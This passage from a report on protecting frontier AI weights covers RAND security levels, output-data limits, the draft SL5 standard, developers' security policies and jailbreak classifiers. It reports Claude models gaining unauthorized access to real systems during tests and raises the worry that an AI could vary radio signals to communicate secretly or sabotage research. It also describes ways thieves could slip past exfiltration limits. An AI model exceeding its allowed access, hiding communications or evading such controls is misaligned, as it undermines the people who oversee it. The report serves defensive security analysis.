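A rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights fails if one person can bypass it. Many software systems have an emergency override, and an engineer may be able to open a file directly instead of going through the tool that asks for approval. Splitting a cryptographic key between two employees means that neither can unlock the weights alone, whatever the software allows. Two employees can also conspire, and rotating the people who give approval makes that harder.

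### Hardened interfaces

Most people who work with a model need its answers or the results of an experiment, not the weights themselves. RAND's SL3 therefore bars even authorized staff from reading the weights directly and suggests several ways for them to work without doing so.

One control is to let people use the weights only through functions that the security team has checked. Customers can send in text and get text back. Researchers who train the model further can send in data and receive the results of each pass through the network without seeing the weights. The team must check these functions carefully. Even if a function returns only one weight, someone could copy the model by running it a trillion times. An engineer who can choose how the system scores the model's errors can work out the weights from the scores.

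Researchers who need more freedom could run any code on a server that limits how much data comes out. Those who need unlimited output could work in a room with no network connection, where guards make sure nobody carries a storage device in or out. The room is the most flexible arrangement, but it is expensive and hard to extend to many people.

These conditions heavily burden research. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals meets none of them, because it gives users full access to the weights. Hardened interfaces also don't stop distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model to imitate the original's answers. To counter distillation, RAND proposes limiting queries and watching for unusual patterns in them.

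### The arithmetic of an outgoing-data limit

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte. A thief who can send out 1 megabyte a second needs about 11.6 days to copy it. If the thief first rounds each parameter to half a byte, the copy shrinks to 500 gigabytes and takes about 5.8 days.

RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will compress the weights, because models still perform decently at half a byte (4 bits) per parameter. A thief may also need only part of the model. Many large models consist of "experts" that each handle some of the work, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore recommends setting limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is.

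| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (1 TB) | Half-precision copy (500 GB) | RAND's cautious assumption (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days | 28 hours |
| 50 accounts with 1 gigabyte a month each | 20 months | 10 months | 2 months |
| 1% of the model's size a year | 100 years | 50 years | 10 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 143 years | 29 years |

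At 1 megabyte a second, the limit gives the defender between a day and two weeks to notice the traffic and cut it off. At 1% a year, the model will be obsolete long before the thief has a useful copy, even if nobody notices the theft. The limit has to be built into the hardware, because an intruder who controls the server can switch off a software limit.

The last three rows use RAND's example figures for researchers' access, and the monthly quota is much looser than the others. One dishonest researcher with 1 gigabyte a month would need more than eight years to take out 100 gigabytes, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only two months. The quota is adequate against a lone insider but weak against a state that has broken into the whole system, so a company that uses it also needs a limit on the total for all accounts.

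RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Both views can be right, depending on the system. A research server may need to send out only a few charts and numbers a day, but a popular chatbot sends out text constantly. At roughly four bytes a token, a limit of 1 megabyte a second allows about 250,000 tokens a second. A company that serves more than that from one place would have to set a higher limit, and a thief could try to hide the weights in ordinary traffic.

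The method also depends on models staying large, and RAND warns that it may become unworkable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit between machines. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder who controls the computer at that moment may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The weights reach the AI chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts them inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. It encrypts anything sensitive again before sending it out. The chip can also prove cryptographically its identity and what software it has loaded, so the company can refuse to send weights to an altered machine.

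RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was a strategic next step for weight security, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still found gaps. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on the computer's main processor. Chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware. And no current product prevents an intruder from combining several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. The chip could check each sequence against an approved list, or the company could allow only large blocks of code that it has verified as a whole, but it is unclear whether either approach is practical for everyday training and research.

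### Vetting staff and suppliers

At SL3, RAND calls for background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors, who might use their influence to get access. Companies should also make it easy for staff to report suspicions. According to a US Department of Defense report that RAND cites, in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest.

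Vetting finds problems in people's pasts, so it can't reliably catch a loyal employee who changes sides later or a well-prepared spy. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for well over a decade from inside the US intelligence community, one of the most heavily vetted workforces in the world. An AI company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, so it needs the caps on access and shared approval even if it trusts everyone with access.

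Attackers can also get in through suppliers. SL3 requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the AI company itself, and RAND extends this concern to air conditioners. At SL5, the company may use only software and hardware that it makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. Few companies could meet that requirement for AI chips, which come from a small number of manufacturers.

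### Monitoring and decoy files

From SL2 up, the company records every sensitive interaction in a log that nobody can edit. At SL3, software also looks for anomalies, such as a jump in outgoing traffic or an unusually long connection, and staff check samples by hand. The system has to combine activity across sessions and users, because a thief could otherwise spread out the theft and stay below the alarm threshold in each session.

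Monitoring stops a theft only if someone reacts before it is complete, so it works best with a tight limit on outgoing data. It is also weakest against the most capable attackers, because most operations by advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them.

A decoy, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to open, can shorten that time because any access sets off an alarm. Few employees should know where the decoys are. But an intruder who already knows where the real weights are has no reason to touch the fake ones. Many experts think decoys are ineffective, and RAND includes them at SL3 but acknowledges that they are controversial.

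### Physical security

At SL3, anyone walking from a public area to the servers must pass at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints. Guards sweep the premises for intruders frequently, such as every hour, and search for hidden devices about once a month. SL4 bans other devices near the machines and offers some protection against eavesdropping on the signals that electronics emit. At SL5, nobody, however senior, may be near the weights unsupervised.

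These measures prevent someone from plugging in a device, stealing a disk or listening through a thin wall. They offer much less protection against force. RAND's list of attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, and a private company can do little about a military takeover. RAND also mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret. A company whose own government has a history of covert operations at home would find it much harder to protect its weights.

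### A draft standard for SL5

RAND's benchmark for SL5 lists measures, some of which did not exist when RAND wrote it. Thiergart and colleagues began turning the list into a specification with version 0.1 of their standard, dated March 2026. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the document states that this does not imply endorsement.

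The draft SL5 standard forbids external links for the entire network on which a company develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. RAND's SL4 still allows carefully managed links between the weights and the outside world. The draft is mainly for a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a company could accept an isolated network because it would get more and more of a model's value from using it internally.

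Inside this network, the company keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", which have even stricter rules. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Experiments designed by AI models run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. To stay within that limit, researchers can summarize results inside the enclave or remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer.

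Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and no network may connect enclaves directly. If the company needs to move more data than the limit allows, people have to carry it on encrypted disks. Training a model across several sites normally requires constant exchange of data, so this rule could make it impossible. The draft suggests, as a speculative alternative, that sites could train separately and synchronize once a day by moving disks.

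The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Two people with the highest of five internal clearance levels must be present at all times. Racks that hold the weights need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding is mainly to stop foreign spies from reading the signals, but Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced AI model could vary those signals to communicate secretly.

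The first version covers only the parts that take years to put in place. Chip makers have to design security features into a chip before they fix its layout for manufacturing, so a company that waits until it needs those features will find only chips without them. Constructing shielded buildings and assembling a well-vetted workforce also take a long time. Most of the other controls needed for SL5 will come in later versions, so a company could meet every requirement in the first version and still fall short of SL5.

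The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether encryption can protect long-distance links against the most capable states. It requires companies to screen all incoming data for content meant to sabotage or manipulate AI models, but says that no available method works against a sophisticated attacker. It limits how much data may leave an enclave but doesn't give the figure, which would determine how well the limit works. The company's own security chief would certify its buildings, though the draft questions whether this gives the same assurance as government approval.

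The draft also mostly doesn't address the commercial problem that a network without outside connections can't serve customers. A company that wants to sell access to a model that needs SL5 would have to keep a copy somewhere the draft doesn't cover, and thieves would target that copy. In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to use off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice to protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state.

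### Why algorithmic insights are harder to protect

A thief who steals algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, may not need the weights at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine how to protect these insights. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year.

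A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but only to run or adapt that one model. To use a stolen training method, the thief also needs computing power, data and skilled engineers, but can then improve every model they build. For a well-resourced state, the method may therefore be worth more than the weights.

The best controls for protecting weights rely on the weights being large, but many research insights take up very little space. If outgoing data were limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, a terabyte of weights would take centuries to steal, but a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 90 seconds. An employee could also memorize the idea and mention it in casual conversation. Experts at the RAND workshop gave the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, as an example of an idea compact enough to leak this way.

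Insights are also spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. A company can keep weights off laptops, but its researchers have to know the methods they are working on, and the company can't delete that knowledge when a researcher leaves for a competitor. An internal AI assistant that has read the whole codebase may also reveal a restricted method to someone without permission to see it.

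Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes of attack. They took most from the work on weights and added six that matter specifically for insights, such as looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of people in conversation, and learning from former employees. The experts they consulted ranked human sources as the greatest concern. They also judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, because these exploit the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords, and take little skill.

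The report defines five insight security levels (ISLs) against the same five classes of attacker. Companies need suitable weight security first, since someone with the weights can infer some of the methods used to produce them. ISL1 adds little to ordinary good practice. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 formalizes this with compartments, labeled documents, separate confidentiality agreements and a ban on personal devices for AI research.

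The upper levels would affect researchers' personal lives as well as their work. ISL4 includes strict rules for international travel, a duty to report relationships, and "canary traps," which are false details that help identify who leaked a document. ISL5 bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or handling protected insights at home, and the company may need to house researchers on site.

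This is hard to reconcile with AI research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed that the upper levels would be necessary against states and very costly, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost. A company can make that choice separately for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of one that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. Such a company could keep a state from copying its model but still lose the method for building the next one to an ordinary criminal group or a single disgruntled employee.

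## Which level of security policies require, and how far developers meet it

As of December 2026, none of the three main developers has committed to reaching a specific level of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic has its own standard, and OpenAI has a list of controls. Google recommends RAND levels for the whole field but allows itself other ways to judge whether its own security is adequate.

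| Policy | Capability threshold | Security | Who should meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Helping people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 standard | Anthropic |
| | Automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 standard | Anthropic |
| | Substantially helping state weapons programs | Probably the ASL-4 standard, not yet written | Anthropic |
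| | Dramatically accelerating AI progress | At least the ASL-4 standard, against theft by states | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Helping people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons | At least as strong as today's ASL-3 protections | Anthropic, as a stated plan |
| | Automating AI research | Controls that bind even the chief executive | The whole industry, as a recommendation |
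| OpenAI, April 2025 | High, in any tracked category | A list of security controls | OpenAI |
| | Critical, in any tracked category | Unspecified; development halts until OpenAI specifies it | OpenAI |
| Google, April 2026 | Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Security Level 2+ | The whole field, as a recommendation |
| | Substantially accelerating AI progress | SL3 | The whole field, as a recommendation |
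| | Automating any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | SL4 | The whole field, as a recommendation |

### Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic began preparing its ASL-3 protections when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It announced them for Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. According to Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025), the protections included a limit on outgoing traffic to stop anyone from copying out the full weights.

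The security half of the standard covers activists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, and state hackers who attack many targets at once with ordinary techniques. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic left out about ten non-state groups with resources like a state's, and state programs that target the company specifically, for example by recruiting an insider or developing a new chain of attacks. It expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't make these attackers much more dangerous. That argument is reasonable for a state that wants the model for its own weapons program, but weak if the state passes the copy on or lets it leak, because whoever receives it may gain a great deal.

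To show that it meets the standard, Anthropic has to map the likely attacks, follow recognized security frameworks and plan audits. It expects the audits to include independent checks of its reasoning, sample checks of whether controls work in practice, and test attacks by renowned professionals. It also expects security and related work to require 5–10% of its employees. None of this defines what counts as passing, but it gives an auditor more to examine than the phrase "highly protected" does.

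In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to end standing access to its model weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. The access would be temporary, with as few permissions as possible. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights.

### The insider exclusion

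Until May 2025, the standard covered attacks by all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Version 2.2 of the policy, effective May 14, excluded attacks by all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic counts insiders as "sophisticated", whatever their skill, if they have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore still covers a salesperson who tries to break into those systems, but not a researcher who can request access to them. RAND expects SL3 to stop insiders, so the revised standard is weaker than SL3 against the employees best placed to steal a model.

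Eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic announced that the ASL-3 protections were in place. The timing raises the suspicion that the company relaxed a requirement it couldn't meet, but Anthropic gives other reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it considered a universal jailbreak a more likely danger than theft, and added that the few employees able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk. For models that automate entry-level research, it argued that the danger was sabotage by the AI inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft.

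The jailbreak argument gets weaker as the other safeguards get better, so a company that succeeds in blocking jailbreaks should worry more about theft. In the earlier worked example, with a filter that stops 99% of misuse and a 1% yearly chance of theft, theft already accounts for half of the expected deaths.

Theft is still possible when only a small number of employees have access, since one thief is enough. Suppose 100 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is 9.5%. Both numbers are invented, but 100 is RAND's cap at SL3 for people who may run their own code on the weights. Anthropic's point about sabotage is stronger, because a model that works like an entry-level research assistant is of limited use to a thief who already has capable engineers. That point would not apply to a model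 that greatly speeds up research.

Critics have also asked who counts as an insider. Anthropic runs its models partly on other companies' computers, and some of those companies build competing AI. If their staff have authorized access to the machines, the definition could also exclude them from the threats the standard covers. The policy requires Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment meet the standard, but that doesn't settle whether the partner's staff are insiders.

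The exclusion may have changed less in practice than its wording suggests. The standard still requires Anthropic to stop criminals, and a criminal who hijacks a researcher's computer gets the researcher's access. Anthropic therefore still needs many of the controls that would hinder a dishonest researcher, such as requiring a colleague's approval. But it no longer has to show that those controls would stop its own researchers.

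### What version 3 and later versions ask for

In February 2026, Anthropic turned some of its security requirements, including RAND's SL4, into recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic didn't lower any protection already in place, and it promised to match competitors' safeguards that were more effective and that it could adopt at similar cost.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic now says that protections for its own models will remain at least as rigorous as today's. It hopes that they will keep it highly protected against most attackers, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers." Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that it was highly protected, which meant improving its security if attackers improved. It still plans to adapt its defenses as attackers change their methods,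 but if they improve faster than it does, it can become easier to steal from without violating its commitment.

The difference mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic declared, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. Version 2.2 had a very similar threshold, two years of AI progress in one, and required at least enough security to prevent theft by states. If that version had still been in force, the declaration would have obliged Anthropic to have ASL-4 security or restrict its models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had objected that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument, and decides for itself what a good argument is. The objection is accurate for weight security, though outsiders can at least see when the company misses a public goal with a date.

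### Google's Security Level 2+

Earlier versions of Google's framework recommended RAND's SL2 for models that reach a critical misuse threshold. Version 3.1 raised this to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples are a team dedicated to insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, searches of training data for tampering, sandboxes for untrusted inputs, testers who imitate advanced hacking groups, and a team that hunts for intruders around the clock.

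These measures mostly help a company notice a suspicious person or an intruder. Google mentions preventing "unilateral access," meaning that one person can reach the weights alone, only when it describes SL3. The recommendation would still allow a vetted engineer to have such access to a model that helps people build biological weapons. Google also adopts RAND's goals for each level but not the accompanying lists of controls, so its use of "SL3" doesn't commit it to every measure on RAND's list.

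Google justifies its recommended level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by arguing that the groups who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a skilled criminal group could steal the weights and sell them to an unskilled one, and Google itself warns that a leak could be highly damaging. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but expects automated defenses and social adaptation to reduce the damage, so it thinks a higher level isn't worth the harm to innovation. Because Google has only one critical threshold for cyber capability, its recommended level would stay at 2+ even for a model as capable as OpenAI's Astra.

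Models that speed up AI research get more protection, because a thief could use one to develop every other dangerous capability. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. It doesn't recommend a higher level because it expects the acceleration to come from many models built into a company's workflows, which a thief who takes only the weights wouldn't have. Once a model can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost, Google recommends SL4 and accepts that this may substantially slow innovation.

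Google's framework also allows further development and deployment without any of these levels if Google "otherwise" judges its security adequate, for example because it matches the security on similarly capable models, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. A competitor's poor security could therefore give Google a reason not to improve its own. However, Google says its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels.

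The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI staff member, welcomes Security Level 2+ as a real improvement, especially against insiders. It also notes that Google doesn't say who can block a deployment, what happens when internal teams disagree, or when outside experts would get involved. Because the escape clause is so broad, who judges security "adequate" matters more than which level is recommended.

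### OpenAI's controls for High and Critical models

OpenAI requires the security controls described earlier, such as outside audits, for a model rated High in any of its categories. For a model rated Critical, it promised to halt development until it had specified suitable controls.

On August 7, 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, it announced stricter controls for its more capable models. These were isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption of the weights, more monitoring, and sandboxes for running code. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, with systems that read the model's reasoning and can alert security staff.

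The weights of a model that meets OpenAI's definition of Critical need special protection. Such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them given only a general goal. RAND's classes of attacker are based on the assumption that these flaws are expensive to find. But a modest criminal group with a stolen copy of the model might have a supply of them that only states have today, and could use them to attack the developer and steal its next model.

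The August list is hard to grade because its terms are vague. "Enhanced" weight protections could mean hardware that caps outgoing data or just a few extra passwords, and OpenAI didn't say which attackers it expected to stop or name a RAND level. It does not appear to have published a standard for Critical security since then. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September, so outsiders know it considered some set of controls sufficient to keep working on the model, but they can't compare those controls with SL3 or SL4.

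### The evidence on actual security

Nearly all public evidence about how secure these companies are comes from the companies themselves. The evidence about Anthropic is the most detailed, which makes Anthropic easier to criticize but does not show that it is less secure than the others.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, after an error in an outside tester's setup gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents partly to a failure of operational security. Nobody stole any weights in these incidents. Afterward, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic began blocking outgoing traffic by default on its computing clusters, strengthened identity checks on internal services, retired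 old services, and cut the number of human and automated accounts that could reach model weights or customer data. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

By then, Anthropic had been operating under ASL-3 for 15 months. Its 2025 limit on outgoing traffic may have applied only to systems that held the weights, so the new default doesn't prove that the earlier protection failed. But Anthropic still had basic security work to do, because it had too many accounts near its weights and was still running old services.

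In late November, according to Mathur, Amodei said that Anthropic had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and planned to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, partly written by Claude. This closes off some supply-chain attacks, but fewer outsiders will have examined the new code, and Anthropic will depend more on Claude not to introduce flaws. In Mathur's account, Amodei doesn't say whether the clusters are cut off from the internet or how much data may leave them, so outsiders can't place them on RAND's scale.

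Amodei also said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this was typical of AI-driven searches across the industry. The number is hard to interpret because it could include thousands of trivial faults, and a thief may need only one serious flaw that the search missed.

A second, independent search would be more informative. If it found 1,000 issues and 900 of them were already among the 18,000, the original search had probably found about 90% of all issues, leaving around 2,000. If only 500 were already known, around 18,000 would remain. Even this estimate assumes that each search is equally likely to find every flaw, but a state would use the most obscure ones. Anthropic could publish the overlap between the searches, by severity, without telling attackers where to look.

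### Anthropic's security roadmap

Anthropic's roadmap is the best public record of how its plans have changed. In February 2026 the company listed possible "moonshot" projects for extreme security, including a small mock research environment with isolated networks, a study of confidential computing throughout a model's development, continuous vetting of staff in risky roles, and a trial in which all researchers would use models through an interface without handling raw weights. By April it had chosen the mock environment and a technique for proving which weights produced an output, according to Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals*.

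In May, Anthropic postponed an analysis of the mock environment's components and costs from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more basic improvements. It said it doubted isolated networks were feasible within the one to two years in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it was more optimistic. It reported that it had built prototype environments to measure the effect on productivity, had begun implementing some of the necessary controls, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

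Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this goal, but acknowledged that it hadn't focused on the matching physical security that the original plan also called for. The other project went better, producing a prototype that checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. This would help expose an attacker who had secretly altered a model. As part of this work, Anthropic also started cryptographically signing all its internal model traffic, and this has caught one harmless error so far.

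Anthropic's main security goal is more modest than the moonshots. By July 1, 2027, it wants to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements to its defenses against attempts to compromise its weights or training. By January 1, it also wants central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behavior by people and models. Anthropic removes details that might help attackers from the public version of the list, so only its full-time employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust could notice if it declared success after completing the easy items.

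A bigger concern is that, if Anthropic's forecasts are right, it will have a model worth stealing for several months before it finishes hardening its systems. Anthropic thinks its AI could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the broad hardening isn't due until the middle of that year.

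### What outsiders can conclude

Few outside checks are public. Anthropic's standard provides for independent audits, OpenAI requires them for High models, and Google says testers regularly try to break into its infrastructure. None of the three appears to have published the results of a test in which outsiders tried to steal a frontier model's weights. Publishing full results could help attackers, but a company could disclose which class of attacker the testers imitated, how long they had, and whether they succeeded.

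Outsiders can therefore only roughly infer which level developers meet. The SL5 Task Force hopes to make it possible for companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so it evidently thinks they can't yet. ASL-3 isn't meant to stop states that target Anthropic, so meeting it wouldn't amount to SL4. Anthropic may have gone beyond ASL-3 with its restricted clusters, but it hasn't claimed SL4. Even a rough estimate is hard to make for OpenAI and Google.

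A lack of known thefts wouldn't be very reassuring, because advanced groups can stay undetected for a long time and outsiders probably wouldn't notice a successful theft by a competent state.

### Whether to require protection against states

The case for SL4 or SL5 is strongest for models that automate AI research, because a state could use a stolen one to build better models. Help with building weapons is a weaker reason, because the most capable states already have expert weapons programs. The main objections are that strict security slows research, that it is pointless unless everyone adopts it, and that no company can achieve it alone.

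The research progress lost to an isolated network can be weighed against the lead that theft would erase. Suppose the network slows a developer's research by 20%, so that it loses 2.4 months of progress in a year. Mathur reports that Amodei puts the gap between leading American and Chinese models at generally six to 12 months. With a nine-month gap, a successful theft by China would erase the whole lead. The network would then preserve more of the lead than it sacrifices if it lowered the yearly chance of theft by more than about 27 percentage points. If the slowdown were only 5%, a reduction of about 7 points would be enough.

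This calculation covers only the lead, not the harm anyone might do with the stolen model. The result depends heavily on the slowdown, which Anthropic built its prototypes to measure but does not appear to have published. A company may resist isolation even when it would be good for the country, because leading American developers are often only a few months apart and a company that lost 2.4 months could lose its place among them.

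Google says its recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field follows them. If five developers had equally good models, and each had an independent 10% chance per year of losing its weights to a state, the chance of at least one such theft in a year would be about 41%.

| Security | Yearly chance that a state steals at least one of the five models |
|---|---|
| All five developers at 10% | 41% |
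| One developer at 1%, the others at 10% | 35% |
| All five developers at 1% | 5% |

Google's argument that one careful developer achieves little holds in this example, which assumes that the five models are interchangeable. If one developer is well ahead, a state can't get the leading model by stealing from the others, and the leader can cut the chance of its theft from 10% to 1% on its own. The developers at the frontier therefore have the least reason to wait for the rest, particularly if they expect automated research to widen their lead.

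When Anthropic explained why it had rewritten its policy, it cited RAND's finding that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible". That finding was about SL5. The ASL-4 requirement that Anthropic dropped concerned theft by states in general, and RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop routine state operations, is less demanding than SL5. SL4 may still be impractical for a model that millions of customers use, given RAND's doubts about protecting internet-connected systems from capable states. A company could more plausibly reach SL4 for a model that only its own researchers use, and Anthropic's plans for isolated environments suggest that it now thinks some of this work is feasible.

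Government help would matter most at SL5. Intelligence agencies can investigate job applicants more thoroughly than any company, know which foreign groups are preparing an attack, and have hackers who could test a system as a hostile state would. Officials could also approve secure buildings, a task the draft SL5 standard leaves to the company's own security chief. The government could do all this without running the company, but someone would have to decide how much officials may see.

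Amodei also proposes a law that would require companies to assess their security risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and would let regulators block the work if the risk was unacceptable. This would address the competitive problem, because every American developer would have to pay for better security at the same time. The law wouldn't bind developers abroad, and a regulator would still need some way to tell whether a company had reached SL3 or SL4. Under close cooperation with the government, the officials who vet staff and approve buildings would also learn a great deal about who can reach the weights and how, which is dangerous if the government itself might one day want to take them.

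## Stopping misuse by people who have access to the model

Developers use several deployment safeguards to stop customers from getting a model's help with a weapon, because each one misses some requests. A user might, for example, ask how to purify a restricted chemical and pretend the question is for coursework.

### One request and six safeguards

The model itself may refuse, because the developer has trained it to decline such questions. This needs no extra software, but it often fails when the user disguises the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried thousands of disguised requests about chemical weapons on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and training alone stopped only 14% of them. Newer models probably do better. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, and it can refuse a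 wider range of borderline requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

An input classifier scores the request before the model answers. If the score is too high, the system refuses or passes the request to a less capable model. The classifier misses requests whose danger becomes clear only from the answer.

An output classifier scores the answer while the model writes it and can cut it off mid-sentence. It may catch the coursework question even if the disguise worked on the model, because the answer would have to describe the purification. It can miss an answer that looks harmless without the question, and it can't take back text already on the user's screen.

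Some misuse is recognizable only across several conversations. In an example that OpenAI gave reporters, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about what security tools can detect in another (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)). Automated systems and human reviewers can connect the two if the developer has stored both. This review comes too late to stop the first answer and misses anyone who spreads the work over several companies' models.

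If the review confirms misuse, the developer can close the account. That stops all further requests from it, including ones the classifiers would have missed, but the person can open another account or use someone else's. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions attempted misuse through credentials stolen from business customers. Closing the account in those cases would also cut off the customer whose credentials were stolen.

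Finally, the developer fixes the weakness. Staff can add a new jailbreak to the classifier's training data, and OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. But the developer can't fix a weakness if the person who found it keeps it secret, and a fix may also block innocent users. When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5, the public version of its most capable model at the time, it acknowledged that a new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

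### Building a constitutional classifier

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. In Sharma and colleagues' example for chemical weapons, the rules block help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up restricted chemicals but allow questions about common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Without the list of allowed topics, the classifier would block far more harmless questions.

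Anthropic then uses the rules to generate training examples. A language model without refusal training writes questions on every topic in the constitution, harmful and harmless, and answers them. Other software translates the examples, rewords them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognize the content however it is worded. Another model invents new attacks. Anthropic also adds harmless conversations written by contractors. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases.

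With these examples, Anthropic trains one language model to score requests and another to score answers. The output classifier produces a new score with every token:

score after *t* tokens = estimated probability that the whole answer is harmful, given its first *t* tokens

In an example with invented figures, an answer might score 0.02 after a polite opening, 0.30 once it names the chemical, and 0.91 when it begins the procedure. With a threshold of 0.8, the user would see the opening but none of the procedure. Checking only finished answers would instead make every user wait for the whole text.

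Training such a score is awkward because each example has a single label for the whole answer. Two answers may share the same harmless first paragraph, after which only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph toward 50%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, solved this for a later type of classifier by giving each token a weight in training:

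weight of a token = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all tokens in the answer

Raw scores are negative for text that looks harmless and positive for text that looks harmful. A token with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with −4, so the harmless opening hardly affects training. Cunningham and colleagues also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, which prevents a single alarming word from stopping an answer.

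### The 2025 study

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks, because a novice who wants to build a weapon needs detailed answers to many different questions and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

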